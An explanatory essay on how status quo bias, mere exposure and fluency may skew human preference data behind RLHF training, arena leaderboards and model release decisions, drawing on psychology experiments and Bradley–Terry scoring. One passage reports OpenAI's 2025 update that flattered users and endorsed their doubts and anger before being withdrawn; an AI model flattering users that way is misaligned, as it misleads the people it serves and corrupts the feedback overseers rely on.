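# Status quo bias in human preference data and its effect on comparisons of AI models

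## How do people's choices between AI answers decide which model counts as better?

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI answers a person chose or rated higher. AI companies train chatbots on these records, public websites turn them into rankings, and product teams consult them before releasing a new model or retiring an old one. These uses depend on people mostly picking the better answer, and research on human choice gives some reason to doubt that they do. People tend to stick with what they already have (status quo bias), and they may come to like things just because they see them often. If raters (the people who judge AI answers, for pay or as volunteers) have these tendencies when comparing answers, a new model could score below an old one that is no better, and training could make new models more like older ones in style.

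### An old answer beside a new one

OpenAI's product announcement *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) compares two models' answers to a question about whether the user can cycle from the Mission, a San Francisco neighbourhood, to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked. The older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, wrote "Probably yes", then added bullet points on rain, wind and temperature, a caveat about coastal mist and a warning about rip currents. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a few sentences that predicted essentially no rain and a noticeable headwind, and recommended bringing a light layer. OpenAI called the new answer stronger because it dealt with the real question first and kept only the details a rider needs.

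Suppose a subscriber who has used GPT-5.5 Instant for three months sees both answers, with the models' names above them, and picks the old one. She may be right, since only the old answer mentions the rip currents and she may have been planning to swim. She may like bullet points, or three months of reading that layout may have taught her to expect it in a good answer. The name may have swayed her because it marks the model she already uses. Or she may have been deciding which model to keep, and preferred not to rework her prompts and habits. Whatever her reason, her choice adds one win for the old model to the data.

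### Where the choices come from

Much of the data used for training comes from paid workers. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models with human feedback, describes a small contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks and much of the early data discarded. A worker holds a conversation with a model, receives two candidate answers and marks which is better, often on a graded scale. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Developers then reduce the grade to a binary label, "chosen" or "rejected". A chosen answer may still be poor, because the worker compared it only with the other candidate.

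Ordinary users supply the rest, sometimes without having asked to. Under Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its site for developers, users may occasionally see two responses to a prompt and be asked to choose one; Google records the choice and which model wrote each response. Many chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for rating a single answer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes relative verdicts, which need only the two answers on the screen, from absolute ones, which depend on a standard that the judge has in mind. A thumbs-down is an absolute verdict, and for somebody who has used one assistant for a year, much of the standard probably comes from that assistant. Absolute ratings therefore seem to leave more room for habit than side-by-side choices do.

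### Training, ranking and release

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made preference data valuable. It trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer. OpenAI outlined the steps when it launched ChatGPT. Trainers chatted with the model, and the company then randomly selected messages the model had written, generated several alternatives to each, and had the trainers rank them. It used the rankings to build a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, the chatbot wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

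The score is a single number that combines many influences. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, lists helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, length, format, taste, the rater's own psychology, and the interface's influence on the rater. If the labels reflect a liking for familiar wording, that liking would be counted as quality too. However, developers prefer labels on answers from the model in training or its close relatives, because each model family has its own patterns of writing. The two answers in a training pair therefore often come from much the same source, and neither comes from the incumbent, the model that a user or company already uses when a new one is compared with it. Any familiarity a paid rater feels is therefore mostly with the text.

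Arenas are public sites that rank models by having people vote between answers from two unnamed models. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was for a time called LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, reads two answers, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in the site's first nine months. The format has since spread to specialised work. *DSArena* (2026) applies it to data analysis and describes earlier sites, including Copilot Arena for code completion and SciArena for questions about scientific literature.

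Arena's votes affect more than its leaderboard. Companies submit unreleased models under codenames, and Arena tells voters in its *FAQ* that their feedback can influence "which models move forward". According to *How It Works*, Arena also passes some feedback to developers, so a single vote may count toward a ranking, a release decision and perhaps the next round of training. Arena also sells companies comparisons of their models, and Lambert reports that this service reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within eight months of its launch.

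Release decisions draw on a wider mix of evidence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one. Before an update, OpenAI runs the candidate model through automated tests and safety checks, and experienced staff talk to it at length, which the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then runs an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. It looks at thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In April 2025 the candidate did well in the automated tests and users in the A/B test liked it, but some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it, found that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it within days.

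That episode doesn't fit a simple account of bias toward older models. The users in the test liked the new version, but staff were uneasy, and some disliked the change in tone and style. A sceptic could have attributed their unease to attachment to the previous model, but they were right, and OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention. A complaint that a model has changed may therefore reflect habit or be the first sign of a fault.

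### From votes to a score

A leaderboard cannot simply list each model's share of wins, because models face different opponents, and one that mostly meets strong rivals will lose more often. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score, written s, for each model. The probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

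Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap in i's favour grows. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the statisticians fix one model's score at zero. They then find the scores that make the actual votes most probable. The site shows closely matched pairs more often because their order is least certain, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote to correct for the imbalance.

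Reward models use the same formula, but each score belongs to a particular answer to a particular prompt. Training adjusts the reward model until the gaps between its scores match the raters' choices.

Published arena scores look like chess ratings, in the hundreds or thousands. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, and call it "purely cosmetic". On the Elo scale used in chess, 400 points stand for odds of ten to one, so the multiplier of 400 applies to strengths measured in base-10 logarithms. The formula above uses natural logarithms, and for those the multiplier is 400/ln 10, or about 173.7:

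Elo gap = 400 × log10(P / (1 − P)) ≈ 173.7 × (s_i − s_j)

If a model wins 55% of its votes against a rival, its odds of winning are 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22 to 1. The natural logarithm of 1.22 is about 0.20, which is the gap in s. Multiplying that by 173.7 gives about 35 Elo points. A 60% win rate corresponds to about 70 points, and 64% to about 100.

A gap of 35 points, which an extra five votes in a hundred can produce, is large near the top of a leaderboard. In the sample ranking that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's public release of its ranking code, about 37 points separate second place from tenth. The formula gives the same gap whether the extra votes came from better answers or from habit.

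Collecting more votes would not correct a bias that most voters share. With 10,000 votes between two equally good models, chance typically moves the win rate by about half a percentage point, and more votes would shrink that further. The shared bias would still shift the win rate by the same amount, but the margin of error would be narrower.

### Bias, preference and the cost of switching

The subscriber's possible reasons for picking the old answer fall under four headings, which people often run together.

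*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988), which first demonstrated the bias in experiments, describes the status quo alternative as doing nothing or sticking with one's current or previous decision. Status quo bias is the tendency to choose that alternative because it is the current one, more often than its merits and the effort or expense of switching justify. The bias can occur only when a person knows, or thinks they know, which option is the current one.

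Familiarity bias, which needs no marker, is the tendency to prefer an option because one has met it, or things like it, more often. The idea goes back to the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who proposed in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1965) that repeated exposure is enough to improve a person's attitude to a thing. By "mere" exposure he meant only that the person was able to perceive it. The person doesn't have to own the thing or have chosen it, so the effect could apply to a turn of phrase or a way of laying out a list, as well as to a brand.

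A person has a real preference for an answer if they like what it contains or how it reads, and would still prefer it if the answers were labeled differently or if they had been used to a different kind of answer. Real preference is sometimes hard to separate from familiarity. For example, someone who has learned to find the wind speed quickly in a bulleted forecast does get more out of the bullets, even though the skill came from exposure.

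Switching models also takes time, because users have to move chat histories, rewrite prompts and learn the new model's quirks. This burden may be shrinking. Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* describes users carrying their histories and prompts from one assistant to the other, with usage limits and prices as the main remaining obstacles. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found that 82% of the 170 active users who gave complete answers had used two or more assistants in the past six months, and concluded that switching costs are negligible. That conclusion seems too strong, because they recruited largely from online technology forums, and a person can open a second assistant every day without moving an established routine to it.

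| Reason for picking the old answer | What could change the choice | Can it act in a blind comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Real preference | A rival answer with better content or a better-suited style | Yes |
| Familiarity bias | A different history, with as much time spent on the new model | Yes, through the text |
| Status quo bias | Moving the "current model" label to the other answer | No |
| Switching cost | Asking only which answer is better, with nothing to keep or give up | Hardly, since the vote commits the voter to nothing |

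In a blind comparison, the judge does not know which model wrote which answer. No answer is labelled as the current model's, so familiarity can affect the choice only through the text itself. Arena discards votes cast after the models' names appear, and Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker. This filter does not remove a model's persona (its recognisable manner, such as its warmth, formality and habits of phrasing). If a voter recognises the persona and guesses which model wrote the answer, the comparison is only partly blind.

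When the models' names are visible, both biases can operate at once. In Arena's Side by Side mode, visitors choose the models and so know their names, and Arena excludes these votes from its rankings. Some comparisons inside products give users only partial information about the models. A user's complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, quotes the message "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT", which appeared above a pair of responses. Users can learn from this message that a new version is being tested, but not which response came from it.

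Even with full labels, it is not always obvious which option a status quo bias would favour. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's definition covers both doing nothing and keeping one's previous choice. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in May 2026, paying users could keep its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Subscribers who did nothing got the new model, while those who wanted to keep the old one had to act, so the bias could have favoured either model.

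## What have experiments shown about status quo bias?

To show that people favour an option because it is the current one, an experimenter has to change which option is current and keep everything else the same. Samuelson and Zeckhauser did this with a questionnaire, which they gave to 486 unpaid students, mostly first-year MBA students, in economics classes at Boston University and Harvard. Each question described a decision and offered two, three or four options. In the neutral version all the options were new, and in the other versions one of them was already in place. If people judged options on merit alone, each option would be about as popular in one version as in another.

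### The 1988 questionnaire

One question asked students to imagine inheriting from a great-uncle and to choose among four investments: a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. In the neutral version, the inheritance was a large sum of money. In the other versions, it was a portfolio with much of the money already in one of the four investments, and students were told that taxes and broker's fees on any change would be insignificant. In the neutral version, 32% of students chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% when the money was already in them and 21% when it was in something else. No student saw two versions of a question, so these figures compare different groups, some of them small (the 47% is 9 of 19 students).

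The table gives some of the results from the versions with four options.

| Option | Chosen when current | Chosen in the neutral version | Chosen when another option was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| 70% of a road-safety budget for safer cars | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| A bid of $115,000 | 76% | 58% | 45% |
| A college job on the East Coast | 65% | 52% | 29% |
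| A red car | 53% | 22% | 15% |

Across all the versions, 46 of 66 options were most popular as the current choice, less popular in the neutral version, and least popular when something else was current. The results for pairs of options matter most here, since raters usually compare two answers, but those results varied widely. When students chose between a job on the East Coast and one on the West Coast, 80% picked the East Coast if they already worked there, but only 21% did if they worked on the West Coast. When they chose between a tan car and a white one, 40% picked tan if the dealer had a tan car waiting and 52% if he had a white one, which is the reverse of a status quo bias.

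Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the pattern in two equations:

share when current = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share when another option is current = 0.83 × neutral share

The difference between the two is 17 percentage points, however popular the option is. If an option would get half the choices in a neutral choice between two, it would get about 59% as the current option. With four equally popular options, becoming the current one would raise an option's share from 25% to about 38%, so the relative advantage grows with the number of alternatives. These figures may be inflated, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser always listed the current option first and some students may have favoured the top of the list.

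Two further tasks showed that a past decision can influence a new one without fully determining it. Students playing a water commissioner divided a limited supply between a town and its farmers. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if he had given it 300,000. Other students leased aircraft for an airline two years running and could change the fleet at no charge. In the version with the clearest effect, 62% chose a large fleet when they received a bad forecast in the first year, compared with 79% of those who received the same forecast in the second year, after a good first year in which most had leased a large fleet. However, two of the four versions of this task produced no significant effect, and in one of those two the difference was slightly in the direction opposite to status quo bias.

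### Health plans and pensions

Students filling in a form have nothing at stake, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real decisions. In 1986, Harvard's 9,185 enrolled employees could choose among eight health plans, several of them new since 1980. They could change plans every year, but only about 3% did in a typical year. Low turnover may only mean that people were content, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser used newly enrolled employees, who had no current plan, as a control group. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 23% of new enrollees. In every age group, those enrolled before 1980 chose it at two to four times the rate of new enrollees.

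This is good evidence of persistence, but it does not cleanly separate bias from what employees would lose by switching. Blue Cross let members choose their own doctor, so someone who had seen the same doctor for ten years had more to lose by leaving than a new colleague did. In 1985 Blue Cross added a cheaper plan that kept the free choice of doctor. Within a year, 466 employees moved to it from the standard plan, more than the usual number of switches among all plans. Employees were evidently willing to switch when they could keep what they valued or at least recognised.

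The pension data are weaker evidence of status quo bias. About 850,000 people, mainly academics, divided their contributions between a fund of bonds and property and a fund of shares. They could change the division at no cost, yet only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so. However, new members divided their money in much the same way as old members of the same age, so inaction had left the old members close to what they might have chosen afresh. Many also had little basis for choosing, since only a third thought their original division had been an informed decision and a quarter called it a guess.

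### What happened when others repeated the test

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original study's questions with American volunteers recruited online, 311 in a first round and 316 a year later. One reason to repeat them was that the original study had, by their estimate, an average chance of only 57% of detecting effects of the size it reported. They published their plan beforehand, used only the four-option versions, and shuffled the options so that none benefited from always being listed first. Participants had to answer comprehension questions, including one about which option was current, before choosing.

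The effect was strongest and most consistent for the road-safety budget. In both rounds, people chose every option significantly more often when it was the current allocation than when it was an alternative, and the smallest odds ratio was 2.47. If a quarter of people choose an option when it is not current, that ratio means about 45% choose it when it is. The college jobs, tested only in the second round, had odds ratios from 1.81 to 4.88. The inheritance odds ratios were smaller, from 1.66 to 3.15, and the differences for the two company shares were not statistically significant.

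The car-colour scenario failed to replicate. In the first round, no colour was significantly more popular as the current one than as an alternative. In the second, tan and red were, but participants chose silver-blue more often when it was not the current colour. Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons. Changing the colour only requires telling the dealer and carries no risk. The customer had not really chosen the current colour, since the dealer had phoned two days earlier to say which car he had. And people know which colours they like, whereas few have settled views on dividing a road-safety budget. The replication was not designed to test these explanations. But results for the colours were also inconsistent in the original two-option versions, so the failure seems more likely to reflect a limit of the effect than chance.

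### Why people stay with what they have

The oldest explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Switching usually means giving up some good features to get others. If the two sets of features are about equally valuable, a loss-averse person gives more weight to the ones they would lose and so keeps the current option.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with coffee mugs. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave mugs to a random half of their participants and then let participants trade. Since the mugs were assigned by chance, about half should have changed hands, but far fewer did. Tokens with a fixed cash value traded in the expected numbers, so the effort of trading could not explain the result. In one version, owners wanted about $7 for a mug and buyers offered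 about $3. In another, according to Research Live's *New frontiers*, owners wanted $5.25 and buyers offered between $2.25 and $2.75. Economists call this gap the endowment effect.

People may show a similar bias when they only imagine having something. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to imagine running a consulting firm that could move between an old building and a newer, better located one, with the landlord covering the moving costs. Students who started in the newer building wanted an average rent cut of 22% to leave it, while those who started in the old one would pay extra to move to the newer building, but only the equivalent of about 10% on the same scale.

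The order in which people think about the options could explain part of the gap. Owners tend to think first about what is good about the thing they have, and non-owners about what else they could do with the money. Whatever comes to mind first gets more weight. A reviewer for Peer Community In, which publishes assessments of research, described an experiment in which participants had to think first about the merits of the non-default option. The default then no longer had a statistically significant advantage.

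Regret is another possible cause of status quo bias. People tend to feel worse about a bad outcome if it resulted from a change they made than if they had left things alone, so keeping the status quo helps them avoid blame, including self-blame. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected regret to matter for investments, bids and jobs, where a person can later find out how the rejected option turned out, but not for the safety budget, where nobody would find out. Yet the safety budget produced the strongest effect in the replication, so regret cannot be the main cause there.

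Sticking with the status quo can also be sensible. Changing jobs or computer systems is expensive, and working out whether a change is worthwhile takes effort. Someone who has already analysed the options carefully may reasonably keep their choice until circumstances change. The fact that an option is already in place can also be evidence in its favour, since somebody presumably had a reason for choosing it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser conceded that students could have reasoned this way about the safety budget, because the question gave them almost no other information. Part of the effect that replicated best may therefore be deference to whoever made the earlier decision rather than bias.

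People seem to be more attached to an option when they chose it themselves. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a lottery in which 27 people each held a football card and one card would win $50, so each card was worth $1.85. People who had picked their own card asked an average of $8.67 to give it up, compared with $1.96 for people who had been handed one.

### Loss aversion or inertia?

*A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion* (Gal, 2006) proposes a simpler cause, which is that people need a motive to act and often lack one because they cannot say which of two options they prefer. Someone may find that any sum between $3 and $7 feels about as good as a mug. That person would offer $3 to buy the mug, the most that is clearly worth paying, and ask $7 to sell it, the least that is clearly worth accepting. The gap between the two prices would then come from vagueness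 about value, not from a special dislike of losing things.

Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in either Denver or Philadelphia, then asked whether they would swap it for one minted in the other city. More than 85% chose to keep their coin. Loss aversion can't explain this, since swapping one quarter for another loses nothing. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, was not persuaded, because the coins were hypothetical and even a trivial swap takes some effort. In earlier research, people did trade identical goods when the experimenter added a nickel.

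Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains. One of their experiments was a better test than the earlier ones. As Collins describes it, participants received either a pen or a chocolate bar. When the experimenters asked whether they would like to exchange it, people tended to keep what they had. When the experimenters made everyone choose between the two items, about the same proportion chose the pen whichever item they had started with. Participants still had something to lose, but they could no longer keep it by doing nothing, and the endowment effect disappeared. Collins points out that the new question may also have changed what people regarded as their starting point, in which case loss aversion would not have applied.

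Defenders of loss aversion mostly replied by citing experiments with gambles. In many such experiments, participants can accept or decline a bet, and because declining means doing nothing, a refusal could come from inertia. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) answered in *Moderating Loss Aversion* that at least ten articles had found loss aversion in choices between two lotteries, neither of which was the status quo. In their own surveys, which covered 17,720 people, experienced drivers were less loss averse about cars than inexperienced ones. Attachment to the status quo doesn't easily explain this, because experienced drivers presumably had firmer habits. But when car buyers considered coin flips for a few euros, losses counted only about 7% to 17% more than gains on average, which fits Gal and Rucker's view that loss aversion is weak when little is at stake.

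Other replies conceded more. In *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, Simonson and Kivetz (2018) called the conclusion overstated but the overall message worthwhile. In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018) argued that people may measure gains and losses from several starting points at once, and that the status quo need not be a neutral starting point.

Loss aversion in gambles seems to hold up against the criticism, at least for larger stakes. Its role in status quo bias is much less certain, because inertia explains many of the same results and the pen-and-chocolate experiment favours inertia. The dispute matters less for preference data, because a rater who owns neither answer gives up nothing by choosing, and one who must click on an answer cannot favour either by doing nothing.

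### How strong are defaults?

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. It is often the status quo, but a form can also have a pre-ticked box for something the person has never had. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies with about 74,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). With an effect of that size, if half of people chose an option when they had to ask for it, roughly three-quarters would end up with it when it was the default. Results varied widely, and in two studies people were less likely to end up with an option when it was the default. Defaults had larger effects when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

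These averages depend on which studies get published. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. It found an average effect of 0.43 and signs of moderate publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish successes more often than failures. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier et al., 2022) reanalysed the same data and estimated a corrected average of 0.04, which would raise a 50% share to about 52%.

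The corrected figure of 0.04 covers a mixture of nudges that includes reminders and information labels as well as defaults. Maier and colleagues considered the evidence inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, the group that contains defaults. They also noted that effects vary enough for some nudges to work well even if the average one does not. The 0.68 for defaults is probably too high, but there is no good reason to replace it with 0.04.

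### The rater's task

The participants in these experiments always knew which option was current, but a rater in a blind comparison does not. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give a commercial example of how much that knowledge can matter. In 1980 the brewer Schlitz ran live televised taste tests with people who had sworn that they drank at least two six-packs of Budweiser a week. Between 45% and 55% of them preferred Schlitz when both beers were served in unmarked containers. These were advertisements, and a near-even split may only mean that the drinkers could not tell the beers apart, whereas raters usually can tell two chatbots' answers apart. But most of what had kept these people buying Budweiser depended on seeing the label.

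Raters also cannot favour the older model by doing nothing. To favour a model, they have to select its answer, as the participants with the pens and chocolate had to select an item. Skipping the question or declaring a tie favours neither model. The choice also has no lasting consequences for the rater. The bias was strong for jobs, where a mistake would be serious and hard to foresee, and unreliable for car colours, where a change was free and people knew their own taste. Choosing the better of two answers is more like choosing a colour, especially when the answers differ mainly in style.

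Samuelson and Zeckhauser found status quo bias strongest when people had only a weak preference, and raters often see two answers of nearly equal quality. If raters can tell which answer comes from the incumbent model, the bias could tip their choice between such close pairs. Even then, they would not face most of the pressures that affect someone leaving a job or a health plan. The 17-point advantage from 1988 is therefore a poor guide to the likely size of the effect among raters, and is probably too high.

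The experiments apply much more directly to decisions about which model to use. A subscriber deciding whether to switch knows which model is current, may have picked it personally, can usually keep it by doing nothing, and has to live with the result. The same is true of a company deciding whether to replace a model its products depend on. In both cases, though, reasonable caution and the real expense and effort of switching would produce the same behaviour as the bias, and may have done so among Harvard's long-serving employees.

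## Do people come to like what they see often?

A rater in a blind comparison could still favour the kind of writing they have read most. Psychologists use the term "mere exposure effect" for coming to like something more through repeated contact with it.

### Nonsense words, characters and faces

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, began with correlations. He gave students 154 pairs of opposites, such as "able" and "unable", and in all but 28 pairs most of them preferred the word that appears more often in print. Midwestern students also preferred the flowers, vegetables and cities with the more common names. Zajonc acknowledged that these correlations don't show which causes which, since growers may plant many roses because people like them.

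In Zajonc's first experiment, 72 people learned to pronounce seven-letter nonsense words. Each person saw two words 25 times, two 10 times, and the rest five times, twice, once or not at all, for about two seconds each time. Zajonc varied which words appeared often from person to person, so that the result could not come from some words sounding more pleasant. He then told participants that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each word's meaning was, on a scale from 0 to 6. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them twice or less. If exposure had no effect, the odds of this happening would be about 1 in 4,000.

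The effect might have appeared only because practice made the words easier to say, so participants in the second experiment just looked at characters resembling Chinese ones. The effect still appeared for 11 of the 12 characters. In the third experiment, participants looked at yearbook photographs and rated how much they might like each man, and the effect appeared for 9 of the 12 men.

Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, n:

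liking = a + b × log(n)

On this curve, each doubling of the number of exposures adds the same amount of liking, so early exposures matter far more than later ones. That explains why other researchers found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. Someone who has already seen a word 1,000 times will barely like it more after seeing it another ten times.

If liking for AI answers followed the same logarithmic curve, a new assistant would catch up quickly. For a user who has read 1,000 answers in one style, about 32 answers in another style would close half the gap in liking, because the logarithm of 32 is about half that of 1,000. This is only a rough guide, since Zajonc tested no more than 25 exposures.

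Zajonc's participants also rated the exact items they had seen. A chatbot repeats its style but rarely gives the same answer twice, so liking would have to spread from old answers to new ones that resemble them. Some evidence suggests that it can. Zajonc cites an experiment in which people found invented eight-letter words more pleasant when their letter patterns were closer to those of English, although they had presumably never seen the words before. Typicality bias, the tendency of raters to score text higher when it is more predictable to a language model trained on ordinary text, would be a similar preference for whole passages.

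### The size and shape of the effect

*Exposure and Affect* (Bornstein, 1989) combined more than 200 experiments from two decades of research. The average correlation between exposure and liking was about 0.26, which corresponds to a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. The size of the effect depended on many things, including how complex the items were, how long people saw them and how many times.

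Zajonc had asked whether liking would eventually turn negative, but he lacked the data to answer that. Montoya and colleagues examined the question in a 2017 meta-analysis of 268 estimates, from 81 articles, of how liking changes with repeated exposure. On average, liking rose at first, then levelled off and fell. They found this pattern for things people saw but not for things they heard. Boredom is one likely reason for the fall, since other experiments have found that boredom weakens the effect of exposure on liking.

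The simplest curve with this shape is

liking = a + b × n − c × n²

where b and c are positive. Liking peaks at n = b/(2c) and is back where it started at n = b/c. A phrase that someone has read twice as often as the ideal number of times would therefore be no more welcome than a new one, and after that it would be less welcome. The two formulas give similar predictions for the first few exposures and opposite ones for the thousandth.

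*Memory enhances the mere exposure effect* (Grimes and Stafford, 2012) reports the experiment closest to a rater's task. The researchers put ten unfamiliar brand logos in the corner of lecture slides, where psychology students saw each one nine times, for about two minutes in total. Three days after the last of these lectures, 230 students chose between pairs of logos, one old and one new. They preferred the old logo 58% of the time if they had first answered questions about their memory, and 61% of the time if they had not. If exposure had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%.

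That is a sizeable shift for a logo in the corner of a slide to cause. But Grimes and Stafford chose logos that people neither liked nor disliked, and even the small remaining differences in attractiveness affected the choices. A rater usually has many more reasons to prefer one AI answer over another, so exposure should matter most when the answers are about equally good.

How often a person sees the alternatives may matter too. In *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) argue that repetition increases liking largely by making an item stand out from the others. They compared earlier experiments in which people had seen certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating of those characters was 0.77 when others in the series had appeared three times, but only 0.20 when others had appeared 81 times. Because those ratings came from different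 experiments, Mrkva and Van Boven varied both absolute and relative exposure in a single experiment of their own. Exposure relative to the other items increased liking, while the absolute number of exposures had no significant effect.

If that is right, an assistant's advantage depends more on its share of a person's reading than on the total amount. Someone who divides their questions evenly among three assistants would give none of them an advantage, and most of the users Awan and colleagues surveyed had used at least two. An assistant would also gain little if its rivals wrote in much the same style.

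Repetition increases liking less for things that people dislike. Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974), in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, found that liking grew with exposure even for items that were initially unpopular, except when something unpleasant accompanied every showing. A stock apology that always comes before a refusal would fit that exception.

### Easy reading

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Repetition, clear type and common words all increase it. On one account of the mere exposure effect, people enjoy what is easy to process. On another, they mistake the ease for liking, unless they realise that it comes from having seen the thing before.

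To isolate the effect of fluency, an experimenter has to make something easier to read without changing its content or how often people have seen it. Reber and Schwarz did this in 1999 with statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed on a white background in colours that were either easy or hard to read. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the easy-to-read ones more often.

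Some of this preference would be justified for AI answers, because a clear answer saves the reader time. But a rater who also assumes that the clearer answer is more accurate is making an error. Raters could favor a familiar layout for both reasons. Fluency may not be the main reason exposure increases liking, though, since it explained less of the effect than salience did in Mrkva and Van Boven's experiments.

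### Things that already exist

People also seem to rate things more highly for existing, or for having existed a long time, even if they have never come across them before. *Longer is Better?*, from the University of Arkansas, describes five studies by the psychologist Scott Eidelman and two colleagues. In the first, participants compared two degree requirements, one of which the researchers had randomly presented as the existing rule. The longer a requirement had supposedly been in force, the better they rated it. Loss aversion could have explained this because the comparison involved a possible change, so in the second study participants only gave their opinion of acupuncture. Again, they rated it more highly when it was described as older.

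An old medical practice may have survived because it works, so its age could be sensible evidence in its favor. Age is harder to defend as evidence about taste. In the last study, everyone ate the same chocolate, but half were told the brand had been on sale for three years and half were told 73. The second group rated it higher. When asked why, people mentioned taste, texture and smell, and nobody mentioned the brand's age. A rater who says they chose between two named models based on the quality of the writing could likewise be sincere but mistaken about the reason.

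People can also prefer something simply because it is the current state of affairs. Overcoming Bias' *Status Quo Institution Bias* quotes a summary of related studies, in which people rated an existing state above an alternative and found a shape more attractive when they read that it was common. *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo* (Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen, 2024) pooled seven samples with 535 participants, who demanded more justification for a change than for leaving things alone, by 0.69 standard deviations. Participants also looked for information that would let them scrutinise the alternative. A user who knows which model is new might check its answers for faults more carefully than the old model's.

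These effects may be weaker for AI than for chocolate. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) found that the effects depend on how much a person resists change, and people who try new chatbots probably resist it less than most. Software buyers also usually expect the latest version to be better. The label "released two years ago" therefore may not help a model the way "73 years on the market" helped the chocolate.

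### What hiding the name removes

Hiding the models' names removes the effects of existence and longevity, as well as status quo bias, unless raters can recognize a model by its persona. It also removes the effect of any liking for the name or logo itself, which users of a popular assistant may have seen thousands of times.

Fluency doesn't depend on the name, since the ease is in the text. Mere exposure is more complicated, because psychologists disagree about how much awareness it needs. The 1989 meta-analysis found a larger effect when items appeared too briefly for people to see them consciously. Bornstein and D'Agostino (1992) followed up on this result in *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect*. In their experiment, liking grew more for images shown for 5 milliseconds than for images shown for 500. Grimes and Stafford were sceptical of the meta-analysis result, because it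 rested on only nine studies of unseen items, and people in those studies may just have been less bored.

de Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, used a method that kept the viewing time equal. They showed a picture to one eye and, in half the cases, hid it from awareness by flashing patterns at the other. After every showing they asked participants whether they had seen a picture. With abstract outlines the effect was tiny, and the difference between seen and unseen items was not statistically reliable. With faces it was clear. Liking for faces that people had seen rose by 0.86 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 for hidden faces. Exposure to faces does not always work, however. The Psychologist describes a study that found no effect, perhaps because people were reluctant to say they liked or disliked someone on the basis of a face alone.

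People probably need to see a thing consciously for exposure to make them like it more, as chatbot users do when they read an answer. They don't need to remember it later. In the lecture-hall experiment, students tended to prefer the old logos even when they didn't recognise them, although the preference was stronger when they did. They also preferred new logos that they wrongly felt sure they had seen, choosing them about 63% of the time. This may be partly because students guessed that the logos they liked were familiar.

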